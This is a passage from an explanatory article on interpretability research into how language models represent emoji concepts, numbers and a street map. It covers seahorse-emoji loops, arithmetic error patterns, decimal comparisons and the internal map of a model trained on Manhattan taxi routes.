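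The lens turns any list of numbers into a ranking of tokens, even if the ranking is meaningless. It gives fairly sensible results for GPT-2, but for the smaller versions of another open model, GPT-Neo, it lists extremely improbable tokens at every layer before the last. The readable results for Llama are therefore some evidence that its intermediate layers encode tokens much as the last layer does.

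They don't show that this information determines the output. The word "seahorse" is in the question, and the model might carry it from layer to layer while something else produces the fish emoji. For example, people who want a seahorse emoji may use a fish or a horse instead. A model that learned this habit from their posts would print the same animals without combining any concepts. Vogel's comparison with real emoji makes this less likely, because the same kind of combination appears just before the model prints the right emoji, but this is still only a correlation.

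A researcher could test the explanation with a causal intervention that replaces the "seahorse" part of the activations with "lobster" and leaves the "emoji" part alone. If Vogel is right, the model should output a lobster emoji. A researcher could also add a made-up token to the vocabulary, with an output vector that matches "seahorse" plus "emoji", and check whether the model outputs it instead of the fish. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.

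Anthropic's researchers developed the *Jacobian lens*, which reads an intermediate layer by estimating how a change in it would affect the last layer, instead of treating it as if it were the last. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention on a model's representation of Spanish that disrupted the model's ability to report the language and reason flexibly about it, while automatic processing of the language continued. The model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact. If the same is true of the seahorse, changing the representation that a lens finds might affect what the model writes about the animal but not which emoji it prints. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* judges that the Jacobian lens finds something significant, but warns against reading too much into explanations that researchers give after seeing the results.

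Vogel's account is still the best available because it explains both the choice of animals and the repeated corrections. If it is right, the loops are evidence of real structure, because the model combines two concepts even though it had no character for the combination to learn from. However, it would build the same combination whether or not the emoji existed, so this part of the account can't explain why the model answers "yes" when asked if the emoji exists.

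### Why the models answered yes

The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from Vogel. The training text may contain many claims by people who think the emoji exists, or the models may generalize from the many other sea animals in Unicode, as people might.

Many people remember a seahorse emoji, often in some detail. Psychologists call such shared false memories the *Mandela effect*, after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Coggan's *You've been picturing these iconic logos wrong your whole life* describes a University of Chicago study in which participants chose the real version of a logo or character from three options. Only 20% to 30% picked the real Monopoly man, who has no monocle. Random guessing would give 33%, so the participants shared a particular error rather than simply being unsure. They also made the same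 mistakes when drawing the images from memory.

The psychologist Neil Dagnall, in Hindustan Times' *In an alternate universe*, attributes such errors to schemas, mental frameworks that fill in missing details with whatever usually fits. A monocle suits a rich man in a top hat, and a seahorse would suit a set of emoji with so many sea animals. Dagnall adds that other people can influence what we remember. Human memory errors therefore have much the same two candidate causes as the models' answers, so the comparison doesn't help us choose between them. Schemas also don't explain every case. Coggan points out that many people remember a horn of plenty in the Fruit of the Loom logo, though it isn't an obvious thing to add to fruit.

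Asking models about other nonexistent emoji could show which of the two causes matters more. The Russian-language site Telegraf.news reports that people also remember an emoji of a robber with a black mask and a striped shirt. If models mainly repeat human claims, they should answer that the robber emoji exists too. If they mainly generalize from sea-animal emoji, they should also answer that there is a manta ray emoji, which few people claim to remember. Both causes probably contribute, but without this kind of test we can only guess how much each one does.

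The models don't seem to have a consistent false record of the emoji. Three of the answers that Artificial Analysis collected gave a Unicode number for it, but the numbers were all different and belong to the deer, beaver and dodo emojis. As with invented package names, a model can consistently claim that something exists without having a coherent picture of it.

A seahorse emoji did once exist. In *Long time no sea* (July 2026), Matt Sephton, who researches the history of emoji, reports finding one in the manual of the Toshiba Rupo JW 95F, a Japanese word processor from 1988. It takes the dragon's place among the zodiac animals, because the Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". The manual also uses the word "emoji".

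Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) accepts the find but doubts that it explains the shared memory, since few people can have used such an obscure machine. The early emoji sets from the Japanese phone companies SoftBank and NTT DoCoMo had no seahorse, and the Unicode Consortium declined a proposal for one in 2018. The find is even less able to explain the chatbots' output. Sephton published it ten months after the loops became famous, and the models described a seahorse emoji in Unicode or on current phones, where there still was none.

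### Newer models

By 2026 the initial "yes" had become less common. The company Opper runs roundtables in which several models vote on a question, receive each other's arguments and can then change their votes. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, all six models voted no in the end. In another session, the older GPT-5 still voted yes and suggested searching for "seahorse" on an emoji keyboard, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 voted no.

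Kimi K2.5's output was inconsistent, though. In the unanimous Opper session, it first stated that Unicode 11.0 had included the emoji, and in another Opper session it stated that Unicode 15.0 had. Chance may have played a part.

The wording of the question also matters. When Opper asked what colour the seahorse emoji is, which presupposes that there is one, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 answered that it doesn't exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash called it "vibrant orange" and Grok 4.3 called it blue. Grok also called the emoji non-standard, but still described its colours on Apple, Google and Microsoft devices.

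A model can print the wrong emoji without going into a loop. In a session about a message that was supposed to contain a seahorse emoji, Kimi K2.5 printed a squid, called it the seahorse emoji and did not correct itself. In the same session, Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that no seahorse emoji exists.

Correct denials don't show that the step from concept to character works differently in newer models. Hundreds of web pages have explained since September 2025 that there is no seahorse emoji, and newer models have probably trained on some of them. One of the models in the unanimous session, Sonar Pro, cited its search results. A model that begins with "no" also doesn't have to produce the emoji. A fairer test would ask for an emoji that doesn't exist and that hardly anyone has written about, such as one of Mount Kilimanjaro.

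## Wrong answers in arithmetic

Wrong sums are easier to analyse than a fish given in response to a request for a seahorse. Subtracting the right answer from the wrong one gives the size of the error, which is hard to measure for the fish, and different ways of storing numbers should lead to different errors.

### Near misses and wrong digits

Suppose the right answer is 395. If a model stored it as a magnitude, like the length of a line, a small disturbance would turn it into 394 or 396 much more often than into 495. If the model stored the three digits separately, a disturbance could affect any of them, and 495 would be about as common as 396.

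*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports the second pattern in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, most of the model's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it often wasn't the last. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o rarely failed on such short sums, but when it added 15 numbers, most of its wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10.

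Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when they differed in a single digit. A model that compared magnitudes would be wrong much less often on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 122. Llama was wrong in 6% of cases when the last digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed.

In other comparisons, the errors look more like those of a system that estimates size. GPT-4.1 was right over 92% of the time when comparing numbers in different notations, according to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), and its errors were most common when the two numbers were close. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that the accuracy of seven open models fell gradually as the difference between two quantities shrank. A model can't compare digits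 column by column when the notations or units differ, so it may have to rely on rough size. But the second paper attributes the comparisons to narrow rules about particular numbers and units, so a gradual fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a model represents quantities on a continuous scale.

To look for the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained probes that map each digit $d$ to a point on a circle:

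$$\text{circle}(d) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

The digits are arranged like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. On numbers outside their training data, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for another model, Mistral 7B. The same method rarely got above 20% in other bases, and it recovered the whole number directly less than 1% of the time. These comparisons show that the probes could not find just any pattern. The Llama result is more informative because its tokenizer has a single token for each number up to 999. Nothing in the token itself shows the digits, so the model must have learned them from how people use numbers.

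Levy and Geva then changed the digits inside Llama while it completed "375 + 0 =" and similar prompts. Half a turn around the circle adds 5 to a digit, so turning the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. A comparable edit that treated the number as a magnitude worked less than 1% of the time. The digits therefore have some causal role, but the experiment only partly confirms the theory. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also store the number in a second form, or that some of the information had moved elsewhere before they intervened.

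### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, investigated how three models add two numbers below 100. They describe the activations for a number $a$ as a point on a generalized helix:

$$\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right) \quad \text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first entry grows with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine entries places the number on a circle that repeats after $T$ steps. The circle with $T = 10$ encodes the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 share a point on it. The circle with $T = 2$ separates even numbers from odd ones. Addition then works as it does on a clock. On the circle with $T = 10$, starting at 7 and turning by 8 steps leads to 5, the last digit of 15.

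"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" uses activation patching to test whether GPT-J represents numbers as points on a helix. The paper runs the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserts the activation for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the point on the fitted helix still raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose compression method and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix had no such effect when the order of the numbers was shuffled before fitting.

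In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the final position, feedforward components in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model combines the two helices. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, so their title's claim that language models use trigonometry is partly conjecture.

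GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The table illustrates why circles would lead to such errors. For 37 + 48, it shows how well each possible answer matches the correct answer, 85, on the four circles, where 1 is the same point and −1 is the opposite one. Weighting the circles equally is a simplification.

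| Answer | Circle for 2 | Circle for 5 | Circle for 10 | Circle for 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 87 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The answer 95 matches perfectly on three circles and nearly matches on the fourth, while 86 matches poorly even though it is only 1 away from the correct answer. GPT-J's real logits also rise and fall with a period of 10. They trend downwards as the answers get larger, which explains why answers 10 too low are more common than answers 10 too high.

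GPT-J sometimes gives answers to addition problems that are 10 too low. Failing to carry the 1 would produce this error, as in 37 + 48 = 75, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the error was not significantly more common in those cases, so it probably arises when the model converts the helix that represents the sum into a token.

### One path for size and one for the last digit

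Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. On one path, components for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a component for "the sum is near 92". On another, components for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a component for "the sum ends in 5". The two paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

This arrangement would also produce errors of exactly 10. If the rough estimate dropped to 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85.

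When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model learned to write such explanations from texts that explain addition, but it separately developed its own way of computing sums during training. A model's explanation of its mistake is therefore poor evidence of the cause.

The trace is also indirect. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's description of the method, says that the researchers trace a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components approximate the original feedforward ones. But interventions supported at least part of the account. The component for "6 plus 9" was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude predicted the year 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the component with one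 for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports causal evidence of a similar division in a range of other models, with separate groups of neurons for the different digits of the answer. The groups appear in models whose tokenizers split numbers in different ways, so they aren't a by-product of one kind of tokenizer.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. In Llama, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle or late layer were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another rule might apply whenever the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons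 each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

The researchers classified 91% of the important neurons into such types, then switched them off one type at a time. On problems to which a type's rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. They also chose neurons for each problem using only the rules that the problem satisfied. Switching these off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

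This explains the correct answers better than the errors. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail when too few of its rules applied, but the failed problems had more applicable neurons on average than the solved ones. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems. That explains little, because a model that chooses the highest logit will fail when the right answer gets too little support.

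The paper concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied two of the same models, conclude that they do use an algorithm. The two teams disagree about what to call the mechanism, but their findings overlap considerably. A neuron that is active for even numbers could be using the circle for 2. In GPT-J, formulas based on the helix reproduced about 75% of the performance of the most important neurons. The model may store numbers as a helix, and the heuristics may be the steps that use it.

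The remaining conflict is about whether the model ever represents the sum as a whole. In GPT-J, the helix of the sum can replace much of the real activation at the final position. This works less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that this model probably uses other methods too. Their account also differs slightly from Levy and Geva's on the tens digit. On a circle for that digit alone, 79 and 80 are a full step apart, but on the helix's circle for 100 they are almost at the same point. A probe could probably recover the tens digit from either.

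### Longer numbers and carries

GPT-J's errors did not come from carrying, but carries matter more when the numbers are long. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies sums of three or more ten-digit numbers, where models often get a digit wrong by 1. It proposes that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it. If three numbers end in 33, 33 and 33, those endings add up to 99 and nothing carries into the hundreds. If they end in 34, 33 and 33, the endings add up to 100 and the hundreds digit increases by 1. Near this boundary, a small error in the continuous quantity is enough to change the hundreds digit.

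This account does not extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, they usually got its parity right, so a 6 might become a 4 or an 8 but seldom a 7. Errors in the higher digits were more often off by 1, as expected from a failed carry. The preserved parity suggests the models track odd and even separately from the exact digit, which fits the idea of a separate circle for 2.

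The tokenizer can also cause errors. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. In 7654321 + 8000000 = 15654321, it cuts the first number into 765, 432 and 1, but the answer into 156, 543 and 21, so the digits 543 in the answer come from two groups in the first number. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), which tested frontier reasoning models on the addition of two long numbers, found that the accuracy of GPT models rises and falls regularly as the numbers get longer, and traced these errors to misaligned groups. The clear pattern in these errors comes from how the tokenizer cuts the text, so it is little evidence of how the model represents quantity.

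### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Many language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an example from the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote out its reasoning. The model correctly found that the whole-number parts are equal, then compared the decimal parts as if they were whole numbers and chose 9.11 because 11 is greater than 8.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". The model then supposedly compares only the last tokens. Tokenization may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) found that the error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on the prompt format, and that the answer was wrong in every test with the model's official chat format. A different format changes the text around the numbers,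 but not necessarily how the tokenizer splits them.

In 2024 the research lab Transluce found that suppressing neurons tied to Bible verses and dates reduced the error. In both contexts 9.11 comes after 9.8, since verse 9:11 follows verse 9:8 and 11 September follows 8 September. If these neurons are responsible, the model has learned an order that is correct for verses and dates and misapplied it to decimals. That would be a brittle use of real knowledge about the world. It would also explain why the error depends on format, since the surrounding text could affect which order the model uses.

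Comparing 9.87 with 9.9 could help to separate this explanation from the rule in Qwen's written reasoning. September has no 87th day and the Bible has no verse 9:87, so dates and Bible verses are unlikely to make a model rank 9.87 above 9.9. A model that compares the decimal parts as whole numbers should still make that mistake.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, still calls the error one of the most pervasive of its kind. But the detailed examples come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that are about two years old. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a smaller reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly chose 8.9 over 8.11 after rewriting 8.9 as 8.90. The strongest models of late 2026 very probably get such questions right, at least when they write out their steps, though a published test of them is hard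 to find.

### Mistakes that a probe can predict

In word problems, a model also has to decide what to calculate. To study this step, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school math problems. They kept the arithmetic easy by using only remainders after division by 23. The problems had billions of possible solution patterns, too many for the models to memorize, yet the models solved about 99% of new problems of the same difficulty.

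Suppose a problem says that X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X and Y is X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y. Calculating E would be correct but unnecessary. The models almost always wrote the shortest solution, which suggests that they had identified the necessary quantities in advance. Ye and colleagues trained probes to check this at the end of the question, before the model had started its solution. The probes were highly accurate, and much more so than probes on an untrained network.

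To get more mistakes, the researchers replaced the question at the end of each problem with a different one. The models then sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need. Depending on the test, the probes classified 90% to 98% of all quantities correctly, but they marked as necessary 51% to 84% of the unneeded quantities that the models later calculated. The models had not yet generated any of the solution at that point, so sampling noise can't have caused what the probes detected.

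These solutions were correct but had superfluous steps. Wrong answers usually began when a model tried to calculate a quantity before it had everything it needed. The researchers applied the probes at the end of the sentence before each of these errors. In roughly 40% to 60% of cases, the probes had already classified the quantity as both necessary and ready to calculate. They could therefore often predict a wrong step just before it happened, but the experiment doesn't show that they could predict a wrong answer from the start.

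The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the mistake disappeared. They saw GPT-4 make similar mistakes, such as calculating quantities the question did not require, but they had no access to its activations.

### Do heuristics amount to a model of number?

These models have a world model of number in the weak sense, because probes can recover the digits from their activations. Interventions show that the models also use this information. They also aren't just looking up answers. Levy and Geva point out that Llama 3 8B correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time, and there are about 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than its training data could contain.

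A world model in the strong sense must be coherent, so it should treat 37 + 48 and 40 + 45 alike, because both equal 85. If the language model builds a single helix for the sum, the two problems lead to the same representation, and errors in reading it should affect both. If it relies on a bag of heuristics, different rules apply to the two problems, so it could easily get one right and the other wrong. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether a model's errors depend mainly on the total or on the particular numbers added.

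Some evidence counts against full coherence. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Probes that Levy and Geva trained on numerals recovered at most 69% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" when these were written as words, so the model represents 22 and "twenty-two" in similar but not identical ways.

A network can learn a more systematic method than heuristics. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model only on six-digit addition and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which reused the addition circuits when it learned subtraction. This suggests that the architecture does not make heuristics unavoidable, and that they may come more from training on general text, where most sums are short.

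Nikankin and colleagues note that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but numbers can be arbitrarily long. Rules about last digits and approximate ranges can still represent part of what numbers are. Claude uses the same component for sums and for journal citations, which shows that such a rule can be quite general. A set of these rules is better described as a partial model of numbers than as no model.

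## Illegal turns in a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

A street map is a more convenient test than arithmetic because it is finite. Manhattan has a few thousand intersections, so researchers can check every turn in a model's directions against the real streets. Vafa and colleagues trained language models only on taxi routes and found that nearly every turn the models produced was legal, but the map implied by their output contained impossible streets. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the real map.

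Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the activations of one of these models and found a nearly complete map of Manhattan. They traced most of the illegal turns to a failure to keep track of the taxi's position on that map.

### Taxi rides as text

The city's records of taxi rides from early 2014 give only the pick-up and drop-off points, so the researchers had to supply the routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each street labeled by one of eight compass directions. They wrote each route as the origin, the destination, a list of moves such as "N", "NE" or "W", and an end token. They left out the intersections along the way, so a model has to infer the taxi's position from the moves.

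Vafa and colleagues built three training sets:

- *Shortest paths* contains the shortest route for each real ride, 2.9 million routes in all.
- *Noisy shortest paths* imitates traffic by randomly lengthening the streets before computing the shortest route. It contains 31 million routes.
- *Random walks* contains 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and turn at random for 3 to 100 moves. The intersection where a walk ends counts as its destination.

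The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on each set of routes and kept the best one for each. The shortest-paths model has 89 million parameters, and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. With greedy decoding, 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of intersections were entirely legal. The shortest-paths model found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes recovered the taxi's current intersection from the activations in at least 91% of cases.

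### Compression and distinction

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map, just as legal moves in the giant version of Connect Four are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. So the researchers also tested the models for coherence in two ways.

Suppose a taxi can reach corner A by driving north and then east, or east and then north. Its legal next moves are the same in both cases. *Sequence compression* measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after both routes.

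*Sequence distinction* uses routes that end at different corners. Suppose a taxi can drive north from either corner A or corner B, but can then turn west only if it started from A. Only the longer continuation "north, west" distinguishes the two corners, so the model should accept it after a route to A and reject it after a route to B.

The distinction test has two scores. If ten continuations distinguish corner A from corner B and the model identifies eight of them, its *recall* is 0.8. If the model treats 16 continuations as distinguishing the corners and only eight do, its *precision* is 0.5. In the compression test, no continuation should distinguish the two routes, so a pair scores 1 if the test finds none that do and 0 if it finds any.

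| Training data | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always distinguished different intersections, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. Vafa and colleagues found the same advantage for random training data in models that play the board game Othello.

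The compression test is strict. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. For each pair of routes, the test samples 30 continuations after one route and checks whether the model accepts them after the other. A single token below the threshold fails the pair. If the continuations are 80 tokens long, all 2,400 tokens have to pass. Even if only one token in 3,500 failed, independently of the others, about half of the pairs would fail.

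The results also depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.79 and left its distinction scores nearly perfect, at 1.00 and 0.97. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted almost anything. The paper correctly says that every model is incoherent at every threshold, but the random-walk model comes much closer to coherence than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. No threshold brings the other two models similarly close.

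### One detour is often enough

The researchers also tested the models on detours by sometimes replacing a model's next move with a random legal one and letting it continue the route. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the share of legal routes from the shortest-paths model fell from 99% to 69%.

This drop understates how often the model fails after a detour. The routes in that training set average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%. About two thirds of the routes therefore had no detour, and nearly all the others must have failed.

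The random-walk model was much more robust. When half of its moves were replaced with random ones, 97% of its routes were still legal, and when three quarters were replaced, 74% were. That figure fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal move that the model ranked lowest.

The press coverage blurred this difference. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. It quotes Vafa saying that accuracy drops from nearly 100% to 67% if "we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". That number fits the shortest-paths model, but a 1% detour rate had no measurable effect on the random-walk model. The published test also overrode individual moves instead of closing streets.

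### The rebuilt map and the noise explanation

The researchers drew the map implied by a model's output by sampling a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. Their algorithm follows the real streets as long as the moves are legal. At an illegal move, it adds a false street to an intersection within half a mile, choosing the one that lets it follow the remaining moves the furthest. This method is lenient because it adds a false street only when a route requires one.

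The map for the random-walk model still had flyovers that crossed other streets and streets with impossible orientations, such as a "northwest" street that left its intersection towards the east. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes into the map.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether occasional errors could explain the tangled map. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid, so they took correct routes and randomly changed the direction of one move in 20% of them. The map they rebuilt from this mixture was much closer to the real one than the model's map was. They concluded that the model was not just making a few errors in writing out routes from a correct map.

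This result rules out slips at random places. It may also rule out a good internal map, but that depends on how the model's real errors arise, and we can't tell that from the output alone.

### Intersections in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. They averaged the residual stream over many visits to an intersection $v$, which gives $c_v$, and subtracted the overall average $\bar{c}$:

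$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

The result, $u_v$, is the model's *feature* for that intersection, a direction in the space of activations. The researchers read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections that occurred in new rides, and 78% of the time for the worst intersection.

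The features also contain the layout of the city. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections outside its training data with an $R^2$ of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A probe on an untrained network of the same design reached only about 0.5.

To find out whether the model uses these features, the researchers moved the taxi by editing its activations. In this *teleportation test*, intersections X and T are both one move from the destination, but the moves differ. For example, the taxi might have to go north from X and west from T. The prompt takes the taxi to X, and the researchers then change the residual stream $h$ at layer 11:

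$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the features determine where the model places the taxi, the edit should change its next move from north to west. It did so in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the features of random intersections. The researchers could test 4,202 intersections this way. The edit worked at least once for 99.3% of them and in more than half of the cases for 94.0%.

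This is strong evidence of causal use.

### Streets and a sense of direction

A map also has to show how the intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the *steering test*, the researchers inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, it was the feature for the intersection the street leads to. For 93.3%, the right intersection was among the top five. The setting is artificial because they replaced the rest of the context with averages.

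The *probing test* uses ordinary rides. For each of the eight possible moves, a linear probe learns to predict from the model's current activations where that move would take the taxi, even if the taxi doesn't make it. The probe was right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of its training, compared with 0.03% with shuffled answers.

The evidence for the streets is therefore good but less complete than the evidence for the intersections. The two tests can also disagree. As a smaller model was being trained on random walks, its top-five score on the steering test fell from 59% to 32%, but its score on the probing test rose from 72% to 83%. The researchers consider the probing test more reliable, partly because the steering test removes most of the context the model normally uses.

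The model keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information from all earlier points reduced the accuracy of the position readout from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the features of the earlier moves barely changed the accuracy, so the model evidently doesn't recompute the position from the full list of moves each time.

The model chooses among the legal moves using what the paper calls a *goal compass*. This is a circle in the activations, where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination with a median error of 18°. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

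### How the wrong intersection wins

The random-walk model's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so the directions of 4,516 intersection features can't all be perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap, is called *superposition*. Only 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among these directions. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48°, where 90° would mean no overlap.

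Because of this overlap, a signal for one intersection also partly activates the features of others, which is called *interference*. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength $w$, and the cosine of the angle between its feature and a wrong one is $c$. The wrong feature then receives $wc$ from the true signal, plus some background activity $n$. It becomes the stronger of the two if

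$$wc + n > w, \quad \text{or} \quad n > w(1 - c)$$

Beckmann and colleagues call the background activity "noise". It arises before the model draws a token, and the same input produces it again, so it isn't sampling noise. Its strength is typically about 55. The table shows how strong it would have to be for the true intersection to be mistaken for another.

| Strength of the true signal | Needed for a similar intersection ($c$ = 0.65) | Needed for a nearly unrelated one ($c$ = 0.08) |
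|---|---|---|
| 450 | 158 | 414 |
| 360 | 126 | 331 |
| 244 | 85 | 224 |
| 171 | 60 | 157 |

A strength of 400 to 500 is common. To reach 450, an unrelated intersection would need more than seven times the typical background activity, which should practically never happen. To reach 171, it would need less than three times the typical activity, and one of the thousands of unrelated intersections probably will. This calculation is simplified, but 171 is the median strength the researchers measured just before the most severe failures.

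Confusing two similar intersections is usually harmless. The model tends to give similar features to intersections with the same legal moves, which the paper calls *affordance packing*. If the taxi is at a corner with exits to the north and east, and the model places it at another corner with the same exits, its next move will still be legal. The model can then use its earlier position estimates to recover. In a sample of rides, the position readout was correct again within five moves after about two thirds of these errors.

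The true signal weakens when the destination is far away, when the route so far is unusual, and when many other features lie close to the true one. Background activity increases as the ride goes on. Most of the trouble occurs when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go.

Late-and-far states make up only 0.1% of the states in rides like those used for training, but 5.4% in the test. A random walk tends to wander around its starting point, so the origin and destination of a training route are typically only 9 moves apart. The randomly chosen pairs used to rebuild the map are typically 32 moves apart. The illegal turns therefore result partly from this difference between the training and test routes.

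In an experiment that changed only the destination token, replacing a nearby destination with a distant one weakened the position signal in 86.5% of cases. This supports the role of distance, but the swap also makes the earlier moves less probable, so distance may not be the only cause.

### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues examined 1,681 illegal moves and assigned nearly all of them to four types. They then removed the background activity among the intersection features at layer 18, kept the true signal, and measured how much the probability of illegal moves fell.

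| Type | What happens just before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection with a partly similar feature is most active | 25% | 80% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is most active, but others add support for illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| Full corruption | A nearly unrelated intersection is most active | 29% | 63% |
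| Give-up slip | Late in the ride, a feature that promotes stopping is active and background activity is high | 16% | 74% |

Strengthening the true signal also removed 56% of the probability on illegal turns in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption, where the signal is weakest.

Another 6% of the illegal moves occurred because random sampling picked an illegal move even though the model gave all illegal moves together a probability below 0.1%. Sampling also played some part in the other cases, since the illegal move was not always the one the model ranked highest. But it can't be the main explanation, because many illegal moves occur under greedy decoding, which always takes the top-ranked move. In the researchers' version of the detour test, which used greedy decoding except when it forced a detour, 25.6% of rides still included an illegal move.

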